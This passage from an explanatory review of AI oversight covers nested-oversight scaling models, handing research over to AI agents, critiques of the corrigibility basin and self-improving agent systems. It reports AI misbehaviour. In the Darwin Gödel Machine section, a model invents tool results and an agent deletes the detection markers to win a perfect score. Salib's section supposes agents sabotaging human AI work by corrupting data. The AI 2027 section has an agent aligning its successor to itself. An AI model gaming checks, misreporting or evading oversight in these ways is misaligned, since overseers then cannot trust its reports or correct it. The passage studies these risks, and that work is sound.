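Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps, up to 20, for a wide range of gaps, and derived exact results for three special cases where both slopes are 1:

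- When the overseer has a very large edge, the best number of steps approaches G × ln(10)/400, or one step for about every 174 points.
- When the opponent has a very large advantage, one step is best.
- When the two gaps are equal, one step is best whatever their size.

If failures are rare, the chain's total risk is roughly n times the risk of one step, so it is proportional to n × 10^(G/(400n)). Adding steps increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is smallest when each step covers 400/ln(10) points, which gives the figure of 174. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps, and the numerical search found nine.

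They also find that if the domain gap stays the same, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. With a domain gap of 300, raising the general gap from 500 to 1,000 increases the best chance of success from 18 to 76 per cent. This happens because the change makes opponents weaker at every level of general ability below the target, which raises the overseer's edge from 200 to 700. But a more ambitious project is not necessarily safer, because if the edge stays at 200 while the general gap doubles, the best chance of success falls to about 3 per cent.

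When the slopes differ, the overseer's edge changes along the chain. Let s be the overseer's slope and t the opponent's. At step k, the overseer is behind by

D − tG + (kt − (k − 1)s)G/n points.

In the numerical results, one step is best once D exceeds G multiplied by the average of the two slopes. Below that threshold, extra steps can help a great deal. Suppose both gaps are 2,000, and that opponents gain two points for each point of general ability while overseers gain one. A single step then succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, while the best number of steps, 11, succeeds 8 per cent of the time. The early overseers hardly ever lose, but the last two win only 50 and 26 per cent of their games. Most of the risk is therefore at the top of the chain, where people are least able to help.

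### Results from four test games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from language models playing four games. At a general gap of 400, with the best number of steps, the model gives these chances of success:

| Game | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than the other games' rates but barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Success generally falls as the gap grows. The researchers' online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success close to zero in all four games once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points, whereas in the paper Debate levels off near 50 per cent.

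In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, and the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where opponents gained more, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps. The researchers conclude that designers should look for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. If the model is right, the form of oversight matters more than the number of steps.

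The percentages are weak evidence about real chains. The 14 models had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points, so a gap of 400 is an extrapolation. The researchers calculated the results for chains from single games, assuming the same pattern would hold over several steps, rather than running a chain. The models played the opponent because a prompt told them to, which may be a poor guide to how an agent would behave if it had acquired hostile goals in training. Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer, which is only a rough proxy for general ability.

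### If successors are not always hostile

In the model, every successor does its best to defeat oversight. If instead each is hostile with probability h, independently of the others, and a step always succeeds when the successor is not hostile, the chance of success at each step is 1 − h(1 − p). In the example with gaps of 500 and 300, two steps beat one only if h is above about 90 per cent. If h is 10 per cent, a single step succeeds 91.5 per cent of the time, while two steps both succeed 88.9 per cent of the time.

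That calculation is biased against small steps because it assumes each is as likely as a large one to produce a hostile successor. Clymer wanted small steps because he thought a large distribution shift was more dangerous. If the single 500-point step has a 10 per cent chance of producing a hostile successor, two steps are better as long as the chance at each is below about 7.6 per cent. Nobody has measured how this chance depends on the size of a step, and the answer could reverse the model's conclusion.

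Hostility might also have a common cause, such as a flaw in a training method that the whole chain uses. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all successors are hostile and a 90 per cent chance that none are, two steps are again slightly better, at 91.8 per cent against 91.5.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a person and an AI agent who both act strategically, without assuming that they are pure opponents. It proves that under certain conditions the person can keep oversight to a minimum without giving up safety guarantees. The result is about when to oversee one agent, so it does not give a best number of steps for a chain.

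### If the steps are not independent

Like the basic formula pⁿ, the model treats the steps as independent. If all the steps in the 500-point example succeeded or failed together, a chain of four would succeed 60.6 per cent of the time, the same rate as each of its steps. Adding steps would then always raise the success rate, up to the limit of 76 per cent. The finding that two steps are best therefore depends heavily on independence. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could compound errors or reduce them.

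Tests of AI agents on long tasks give examples of both. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed single segments of software work 94.9 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, it would have completed about 35 per cent of 20-segment sequences, but it completed 72.7 per cent. One reason is that a model able to handle the early segments can usually handle the later ones. Another is that the graders did not recheck every intermediate result, which makes the gap look larger than it is. On the other hand, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after an agent departs from the normal course of a task, it is 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so at the next call. Neither test involved an agent trying to defeat an overseer, so these are only analogies.

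Shared weaknesses could also lower the chance of success at every step. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In a chain with small steps, each overseer is very similar to the successor it checks, so it may miss exactly the faults that successor has. Adding overseers that miss the same faults would not solve this, and according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), existing oversight methods lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

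### If people can try again

The model doesn't include retries. They wouldn't help if every candidate were hostile, because an overseer that catches 60.6 per cent of hostile candidates has a 92 per cent chance of missing at least one of five. Retries help only when some candidates are sound, as in MacDermott's example of selecting models with a test.

Developers may need a chain to succeed more than once. Engels and colleagues consider a case where developers run the chain at regular intervals and any failure permanently ends human control. With one run a year and a 10 per cent chance of failure each time, the chance that people are still in control falls below half after about six and a half years.

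Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, studied repeated oversight without assuming independence. In their method, a strong agent proposes several actions, and weaker overseers score each of them against a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

U − λΔ,

where U is the strong agent's own score for the action, Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the fallback, and λ is the current level of caution. After each action, people or software check whether it did harm. The level of caution changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the target rate of harm, and η controls the size of the adjustment.

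With a target of 5 per cent and η equal to 0.1, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the system meets, provided that enough caution always leads back to a safe fallback. In tests on a modified set of programming tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent, and the rate of harm closely matched the target.

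This guarantee is stronger than any in the nested model, but it is of a different kind. It allows some failures, so it suits harms that people can notice and survive. It does not help against a successor that takes permanent control at its first opportunity, because there are no later decisions to correct. The method also never promotes the strong agent to overseer, a step that a chain requires.

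### From overseen to trusted

The nested model assumes that an agent becomes completely trustworthy once its overseer wins. But the games test whether an overseer can detect or contain a hostile agent, and an agent that loses is still hostile. Before it could oversee anything, someone would have to change its goals or replace it with an aligned agent of the same ability. The model leaves out the chance that this fails, which biases its figures toward optimism, although its assumption of constant hostility biases them toward pessimism.

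Experiments in which one model trains the next come closer to testing this part of a chain. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes OpenAI's tests of strong models trained on the answers of weaker ones. The researchers took the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could have achieved with correct answers, and measured how much of it the strong model recovered. On chess puzzles, it could recover more than 40 per cent when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest. Training in stages through two intermediate models gave much better results than a single step.

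The same technique brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting which answers people would prefer, the task closest to alignment. In both settings, the share recovered did not fall as the gap between the models grew, so smaller steps had no loss to prevent. This agrees with the nested model's main lesson, that splitting a step helps only if the large step is much harder than the small ones. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried a chain with one intermediate model and found that it gave some protection against the weak teacher's errors but still let too many through.

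A more recent experiment favoured the single step. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. They then used it to teach larger models, either directly or through a chain of intermediate sizes, by scoring the solutions the larger models wrote.

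| Size of final model (parameters) | Direct teaching | Through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7 billion | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14 billion | 77.7% | 76.8% |

Every chain ended slightly below the direct route, and longer chains ended slightly below shorter ones. The experiment measured mathematical skill in models with no reason to resist their teachers, so it is weak evidence about hostile successors. But it raises a doubt about the nested model's assumption that an agent's skill as an overseer depends only on its general ability. An intermediate teacher that solved 53.0 per cent of the problems produced a slightly worse student than the original teacher, which solved only 39.8 per cent. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only part of what the first teacher learned. If oversight works the same way, an agent in the middle of a chain could be more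 capable than its predecessor but worse at judging its successor.

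## Handing over to the weakest agents that suffice

At some point in a chain, people have to stop checking every new agent and rely on the agents to check one another. Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) for doing this early, with agents only slightly more capable than automating safety research requires. Those agents would build and align the rest of the chain.

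Greenblatt and Stastny call the handover "deference". After the handover, the agents do virtually all the work of developing successors, handle dangers from outside the project and make strategic decisions. Deference is full when people trust the agents with everything and could not contain them if they turned out to be hostile. It can be partial, for example if people stay in charge of strategy until a later agent is good enough to take on that role. The agents should stay corrigible to some group of people throughout, which includes telling that group the truth and preventing later agents from interfering with its control. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

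The proposal is for a project that is short of time. Greenblatt and Stastny think a rushed handover would be hugely risky, and they would much rather have more time. But if nobody can get more time, they think it is probably the best option available. They expect agents to handle the later steps better than people could. Christiano expects this too, and would leave most of the problem of self-improvement to the first agent that reasons as well as people do. Clymer had a similar hope for the simulated researchers in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*.

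Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that developers have separately dealt with scheming and anything else that would make tests highly misleading, such as an attacker tampering with the training data. That leaves the risk from agents that have no hidden plans but are not wise, competent or well aligned enough for the job. On the path they expect by default, such agents account for somewhat more of the risk than scheming does. But for a careful developer with months to spare, they think most of the remaining risk comes from schemers, so their assumption leaves out most of the danger to the kind of project that might follow their advice.

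### Reasons to stop at the minimum

The first agents would still have to be about as good as top human experts at safety research and strategy, including on confusing questions where nobody can check the answer. Greenblatt and Stastny would not want the agents to think much better than that.

More capable agents are more likely to scheme, and people find it harder to judge their work on any given task. Greenblatt and Stastny suspect that, not far above the minimum needed for a handover, extra capability makes an agent harder to align well even if it never schemes. A weaker agent is also easier to contain during training and in the months before the handover, and it does less damage if someone steals it or uses it to seize power.

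Handing over to a stronger agent may save little time, even though speed is the obvious argument for it. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that agents at the level of top experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people, so the slow part is the months that people need to prepare the handover. Suppose that preparation takes 90 days and the agents then do work that would take people a year. Agents that work 20 times as fast as people finish on about day 108, and agents that work 500 times as fast finish on day 91, less than three weeks earlier.

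This comparison depends on how much work there is. If the work would take people ten years, the slower agents finish on about day 273 and the faster ones on day 97, which could matter a lot if a rival is close behind. Greenblatt and Stastny accept that a more capable agent might be better if the first agents needed a long, slow period of improvement, but they think this is unlikely. The first agents could also decide to hand over to faster ones, and they would have far more time to study that decision than people would.

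Greenblatt and Stastny also distrust the motives for waiting. A company may postpone handing decisions to AI while it continues to increase capability, because the handover sounds more frightening than training a more powerful AI. In the meantime, it may come to rely on AI wherever this is profitable. It would then be taking most of the risk without having prepared its agents for the safety work that could reduce that risk.

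However, even the weakest agent that suffices may be close to superhuman. Deference involves problems with little data, so it might require an agent that learns from a few examples as efficiently as a top human expert. Such an agent could soon become far better than people by training on more data than anyone sees in a lifetime. Greenblatt and Stastny guess, though not confidently, that agents don't need to learn this efficiently because they can make up for slower learning in other ways.

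Developers could defer to less generally capable agents if they trained those agents in the skills that safety work needs. Forecasting is one such skill. Developers can score forecasts, and training on them may improve an agent's judgement on questions that developers cannot score. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve skills that are easy to measure, but less reason to improve an agent's judgement where feedback is poor.

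### Errors that shrink

The first agents would not need to be perfect if they improved their successors' alignment and judgement as well as their capability. Greenblatt and Stastny say an agent is in the "Basin of Good Deference" if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure that its successors are more so.

This extends an older idea that a sufficiently corrigible agent would help people make it more corrigible. A corrigible agent with poor judgement might still increase capability too quickly and hand over to a seriously misaligned successor, so corrigibility is not enough here.

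The first agent in such a process determines whether faults shrink or grow. Suppose that a single number measures an agent's faults, and that an agent with faults x builds a successor with faults x²/10. If the first agent scores 5, its successor scores 2.5 and the next about 0.6. If the first scores 12, the next three score 14.4, 20.7 and 43. Faults shrink only if the first agent scores below 10. Nobody knows where this threshold is for real agents, or how to measure their distance from it.

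Long chains would be much safer if the risk of failure shrank with each step. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of failure, a hundred-step chain succeeds only 0.6 per cent of the time. But if the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves with each step, a chain of any length succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time, because the later steps add almost no risk.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest, as a target, that handing the work to the first agents should be as acceptable as giving it to a diverse group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers. The agents would have to remain that reliable throughout a project that might involve hundreds of thousands of copies working at 50 times human speed for months. At that speed, each copy would do more than 12 years of work in three months. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that most of the difficulty is in getting agents to safely match top experts for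 any reasonable period, such as a month. After that, the agents could work out how to remain aligned for the equivalent of a decade.

Leading safety researchers disagree strongly about what to do, which casts doubt on using them as the standard. Greenblatt and Stastny think the judgement of many of these researchers would be good enough anyway, although poor choices might make the work several times slower. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest combining different ways of reasoning about uncertain questions. One commenter objected that the researchers each act on their own view instead, so agents that reason like them might have the same bias.

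Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but they do not know exactly how it works or how easily an agent could get into it. They worry more that the basin is very hard to reach than that it does not exist. If it does not exist, agents could still do other work, but people could not leave the alignment of successors to them. The project would need another way to finish, such as a pause of several decades in which people did the alignment research.

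### The cost of staying in the basin

Agents in the basin still have to work to keep their successors there. Greenblatt and Stastny use "deference-goodness" for improvements in alignment, judgement and relevant skills that go beyond a general gain in capability. The "deference-goodness tax" is the effort spent on these improvements as a share of the effort spent on capability. If agents spend 100 units of research making a successor more capable and 50 keeping it in the basin, the tax is 50 per cent.

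The alignment tax matters because a rival may spend no time on alignment. Suppose the agents have to build three more generations before they can make the situation safe, and each generation takes ten days of capability research. A rival 30 days behind that does the same research but no alignment work finishes on day 60.

| Tax on each generation | Extra days | Agents finish on |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, then 50%, then 20% | 17 | Day 47 |
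| 100% throughout | 30 | Day 60 |
| 150% throughout | 45 | Day 75 |

In the first case, the agents finish 13 days before the rival. In the last, they finish 15 days too late unless they gain time by negotiating with the rival, sabotaging it or persuading a government to act. They could also publish their alignment methods, which would make the rival less dangerous. Greenblatt and Stastny say that staying in the basin could take ten times as much effort as increasing capability, in which case even one generation would add 100 days.

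They expect the tax to become small eventually. Alignment research probably benefits more from additional thinking, relative to computing power, than capability research does, and agents would make thinking abundant. The agents could also reduce the tax by accepting more risk. But they might not know how large the tax was, because deference-goodness may be harder to measure than to improve.

Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively estimate that agents with a good start would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month. They put a question mark after the figure and do not derive it from a model. They are also very uncertain how to estimate the chance of a good start. If that chance were 50 per cent, and a bad start always led to failure, a 90 per cent chance after a good start would mean a 45 per cent chance overall.

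### When the tests run out

Christiano introduced the idea of a basin in his work on corrigibility. He argued that an agent with only a rough understanding of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wanted it to understand them better. It would therefore help people correct it, and would build successors that shared their preferences more closely. He compared a chain of such agents to people walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small mistake does not take them off course.

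A critic argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that this picture is too hopeful. In practice, the basin means ordinary engineering, where people build something, watch it fail, work out why and fix it. Corrigibility helps because the agent does not resist repairs, but engineers can only repair failures they can see and understand. The critic expects them to fix those quickly, then run out of visible failures to learn from before they reach the most important problems.

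The critic's main analogy is a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but has to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builder will soon fix any leaks, because they appear on the lake. Fixing only the faults found on the lake would not make the ship strong enough, and the hard part is allowing for problems that don't appear there. The builder has to estimate the greatest force that waves could exert, work out how strong each part must be and test the parts separately, then allow for salt, sea life and human error.

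For an AI, the equivalent of the storm might come after it has helped with ten large research projects. By then, it will have improved itself with its engineers' approval, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. It will have done little of this when people first test it.

The critic thinks machine learning makes the problem worse because engineers who train away bad behaviour cannot tell whether they removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test.

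The critic uses examples from human psychology to show how a fault could go undetected. A person may not notice a desire until they gain the means to satisfy it. They may drop habits that pleased a teacher once they examine those habits carefully. They may also try to satisfy an imagined mentor, but only on subjects where the mentor knows more, so the mentor matters less as they learn. An agent with a similar fault could pass every test without hiding anything. The objection therefore applies even to the non-scheming agents that Greenblatt and Stastny consider.

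A corrigible agent might sincerely want to warn its designers about such faults. But before conditions change, the agent, like its designers, can only speculate about how the change will affect it.

The critic also considers some ways to improve the process:

- Developers could study models' internal workings and learn more about how training affects behaviour. The critic agrees that every fault they fix improves the odds, but expects the benefit to level off once they have fixed the visible ones.
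- They could keep testing and retraining the agent while it does research and improves itself. But by then it would be a better researcher than people are, and if it found that it no longer wanted correction, it could recognise the tests and pass them.
- They could read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. A desire that the agent has not yet discovered would not appear there. A capable model might also consider the consequences of writing down a thought before doing so.

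The critic expects developers to find ambiguous signs of trouble, retrain the agent until the signs disappear, and then give it more freedom. The critic predicts that the agent would stop cooperating at some point nobody can foresee. After considering several theories of how an intelligent system might work, and which faults could survive testing under each, the critic thinks this approach is almost certain to fail. The critic acknowledges that this exercise can overestimate the danger because it encourages people to invent implausible faults.

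Redwood Research's plan depends on an assumption that the critic rejects. Greenblatt and Stastny assume that ordinary changes in conditions alone are unlikely to make good tests highly misleading, although they expect the shift from testing to deference to be massive. They partly answer the critic by asking that developers use methods the developers understand, instead of any change that raises test scores. But they also expect the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months.

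The critic can imagine one good outcome, in which engineers or their AI agents realise that they cannot find and fix faults well enough, and push for a pause while researchers develop designs that people can understand. Agents that had taken over a project could also recommend a pause, but Greenblatt and Stastny warn that a company might refuse to slow down.

### Replies to the objection

Commenters on the critic's essay suggested that faults could become visible before it was too late. One said an agent might notice a problem as it emerged and report it while still wanting to help. The critic agreed that this could happen when the change is gradual, such as when an agent slowly comes to know more than its overseer. But the critic expected many changes to be sudden, because a person who decides a habit is not worth keeping usually stops endorsing it immediately.

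Others answered that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religion usually lose it in stages. The critic accepted the comparison with religion, in which developers are like a pastor trying to reverse the loss of faith, and conceded that this sometimes works. But an AI doing AI research would have more ways to change itself than a person, and more at stake.

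Another commenter challenged the shipping analogy. Shipbuilders can put bolts in warm seawater, where a month of rusting matches ten years at sea, and then test their strength. Much of safety engineering consists of such tests, and the commenter expected AI researchers to develop their own. The critic replied that extending the results of a safe test to a dangerous situation requires theory that AI researchers do not yet have. A shipbuilder can measure how much faster bolts rust in warm water, but nobody knows what short test of an AI would match years of research and self-modification.

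The same commenter thought the agent would take over more of the work as it became more capable. If it knew that its goal was to serve people and that it was unsure what they wanted, it would study them and treat their corrections as evidence. The critic objected that such an agent would stop accepting correction once it became certain enough. The commenter answered that a good reasoner would question its own assumptions if it received a correction it had given a one-in-a-billion chance. But the critic was more concerned about faults that an agent would still endorse after careful thought, and evidence about what people want does not give the agent a reason to remove those faults.

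When asked whether the argument simply assumes that the agent is not corrigible underneath, the critic said this was closer to a conclusion. Many different motives can produce the same good behaviour in training, so the agent is unlikely to start without flaws, and later training may not select against the ones it has.

A sympathetic commenter came to agree that there is little or no basin, but still expected useful work from an agent of roughly human ability that behaves well and has not yet discovered any conflict with its designers. Greenblatt and Stastny want to hand over to an agent at about this level. An agent no more capable than necessary is probably easier to test in realistic conditions. But they also want it to do the equivalent of a decade or more of research, and the critic expects that kind of change to reveal hidden faults.

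### An agent with reason to hold back

People cannot rely on an agent outside the basin to align its successors with human interests. But the agent might fear its successors, as Salib described in May 2024, and so not build any until it could align them with itself.

He imagines an AI whose designers reward it for making paper clips. It could give a successor the same objective, but if that objective counts only the clips an agent makes itself, the successor will compete with it for metal. Even if both agents are given one shared objective, each may learn a goal that only resembles it. The first might come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor values casting them. The successor would then make more paper clips but fail by the first agent's standards.

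Salib cites an experiment in which something similar happened. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were always fewer keys than chests in training, so the AI learned to collect every key. When they put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, even though half were useless.

Whether an agent holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, understanding the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders.

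| Order of emergence | What the agent does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, understand, align | Improves itself at first, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, understand | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Understand, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Understand, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself safely | Low |
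| Align, understand, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, understand | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely. To understand the risk, an agent only has to know that it has goals and that a more capable agent might not share them. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to make a capable agent than to make one with the right goals. Most people can follow the argument about AI risk, but few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

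He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems can influence it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. He also argues that an agent would likely learn alignment before self-improvement only if alignment were easier. Since people can already improve AI, they would probably solve alignment soon in that case too.

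This prediction applies only to agents that act on their own goals. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used to devise training methods for other models did so because researchers assigned them the work. An agent assigned such work can help build a successor without considering whether the successor threatens it.

Understanding a risk is also not enough to make an agent avoid it, as people show by continuing to develop AI. Salib blames competition for this, and suggests that AI systems could cooperate better than people because they might reveal their plans by showing one another their code, and because there may be few of them at first. He also suggests that they might stop people from building more capable AI by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. Such sabotage would slow the chain, but it would be disastrous in an agent that people relied on for safety research.

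An agent may also prefer building a risky successor to building none. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that it thinks has a 10 per cent chance of sharing its goals. If a successor of its own design would have a 40 per cent chance, it has reason to build one immediately, even though that successor would probably have different goals. An agent has the least incentive to wait when it expects to lose its position anyway.

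### A successor aligned with whom?

The pause that Salib describes could end once an agent learned to align a successor with itself, and if that agent did not serve people, its successor would not either. Critics raised this objection immediately. Salib himself warns that if people pushed AI to superhuman ability, it would probably solve alignment before they did and then build more capable systems that did not serve human interests.

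One critic added that the pause might be shortest for the most dangerous agents, because a simple goal such as making paper clips may be easier to pass on than the full range of human values. Another doubted that a goal's complexity matters much compared with the difficulty of passing on any goal reliably.

Deference could also shorten the pause. People would give the agents the time and computing power to learn how to align successors, but could not properly check the results. An agent with other goals could use the same research to build a successor that served the agent instead of people.

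*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings that illustrate the difference. In it, the company OpenBrain uses a series of AI agents to automate its research. One of them, Agent-4, is a better AI researcher than any person, but it has goals that OpenBrain did not intend. The company finds evidence of this but no proof. In the first ending, it keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-4 can align its successor, so Salib's argument gives it no reason to avoid building one. The chain passes on Agent-4's goals, and people lose control.

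In the second ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to weaker agents. In the comments on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, the critic quotes its plan, which has five steps:

1. Build Safer-1, which is misaligned but controllable because it reasons in English that people can read.
2. Try out different training environments on it, and read its reasoning to see which of the intended goals it has learned.
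3. Use a better environment to train Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can still read.
4. Build Safer-3, a much better researcher whose reasoning Safer-2 can follow but people cannot.
5. Repeat the fourth step, so that each agent oversees a more capable one.

The critic thinks this plan fails at the second step. That step is to find training environments that produce corrigible-looking reasoning, but an agent can reason this way without being corrigible. The fourth step then relies on Safer-2 to supervise work that people do not understand, so they would not notice if Safer-2 betrayed them.

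A commenter asked why Safer-2 could not pass on its goals as successfully as Agent-4 does in the other ending. If Safer-2 is aligned, the scenario gives no obvious reason why it could not. The two chains would then differ mainly in the goals of the agent that starts the unsupervised part, and the critic doubts that people can verify those goals.

Capability does not distinguish the two agents either, because the commenter understood Safer-2 to match Agent-4's level of research ability. On *AI 2027*'s scale, Greenblatt and Stastny would hand over to agents slightly above that level. A company following their advice would therefore still have to find out whether its agent was more like Safer-2 or Agent-4, and be willing to stop if the evidence was bad. OpenBrain has the same evidence about Agent-4 in both endings, but acts on it in only one.

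## Systems that already improve themselves or train stronger models

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, agents build their own successors. Researchers have already built systems that rewrite their own code, and others that search for ways to train a stronger model. Several are based on the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The systems based on it rely on test scores instead of proofs to show whether a rewrite helps.

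### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs. One acts in the environment and can use any ordinary learning method. The other proposes rewrites of the machine's code and searches for a proof that making one of them now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function, which takes into account the resources that computation uses.

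A rewrite must beat "leaving the code as it is", which is a high standard because an unchanged machine would keep searching and might find something better. If a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 105, but continuing to search would raise it to 110, the machine must reject the rewrite. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite the machine accepts globally optimal, given its axioms and resources.

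A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and the Löbian obstacle limits what it can prove about later versions of itself. Engineers improve programs all the time without such proofs, by trying a change and measuring the result. Their practice counts against Schmidhuber's reason for not worrying about the limits of proof, since he thought people could not do much either without a proof that a change was useful.

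### Replacing proof with a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, apply the engineers' method to self-improvement. They argue that for most changes to an AI system, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. Even a tool that seems sure to help a coding agent, such as one that runs tests, may suit one model but confuse another.

Their agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which contains its prompts, tools and working methods. The system changes only the code. It starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of descendants, which it extends by repeating five steps:

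1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent and a large number of children makes it less likely, but every agent has some chance.
2. It examines the logs of the parent's attempts at test tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten test tasks, and more if it does well.
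5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller. One likely reason is that choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky agents.

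The remaining gain is real and came from ordinary engineering. The agents learned to replace individual passages instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best. These changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 59.5 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with the improved code, compared with 19.0 per cent with the original.

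Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the first agent making all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In another version, each agent replaced the one before it, and a single bad change made later improvements harder. In the full system, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that every successor must beat its parent would have ended that line. Such setbacks are tolerable when the agents are small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do little harm, but would not be if the agents were powerful enough to resist replacement.

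### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues found that the model sometimes falsely reported using tools. When its input was very long, it would write a command and a report that all the tests had passed, without running anything. They used the Darwin Gödel Machine to search for a fix.

To detect the invented reports, the researchers had the program insert special markers whenever it ran a real tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2 points for using real tools and inventing nothing.

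Over 150 rounds, the best agent that didn't cheat scored 1.67. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had been instructed not to change the markers, but it removed the code that inserted them, so the model could still invent results without the test detecting them. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see that code.

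The longer the search, the more likely it is that an agent that cheats in this way will get the top score. Suppose that each new agent has a 1 per cent chance of finding a trick that earns a perfect score, and that honest agents never earn one. After 150 agents, there is a 78 per cent chance that the top scorer is a cheat. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not distinguish the two kinds of agent, so the researchers had to recognise the trick themselves.

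### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, human-designed procedure to decide which feature an agent should add. It can still become better at improving itself because its test tasks and its self-modification both involve coding. This would not work if the test tasks were writing poetry, since an agent that writes better poems is not necessarily better at editing its own code.

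In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work that the researchers score, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The first meta agent received little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. Later ones added a record of past scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. One entry in that memory recorded that the latest version had accepted 94 per cent of the papers it reviewed, and listed an over-correction in the previous round as the cause.

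The hyperagents did about as well as the original system on coding and also improved at other work. After 100 rounds, their median accuracy at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper was 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an agent designed by people. The first hyperagent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

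The researchers tested whether the meta agents had learned something general by giving them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, meta agents with experience of other tasks produced graders with a median accuracy of 62 per cent, while the original meta agent's graders still scored zero. This is good evidence that skill at improving agents can carry over to a new subject.

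Zhang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that the process speeds up as it goes on. In a 200-round run in which the meta agents could keep improving, the experienced ones reached 64 per cent and those starting from scratch reached 61 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

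### Letting the evaluator improve

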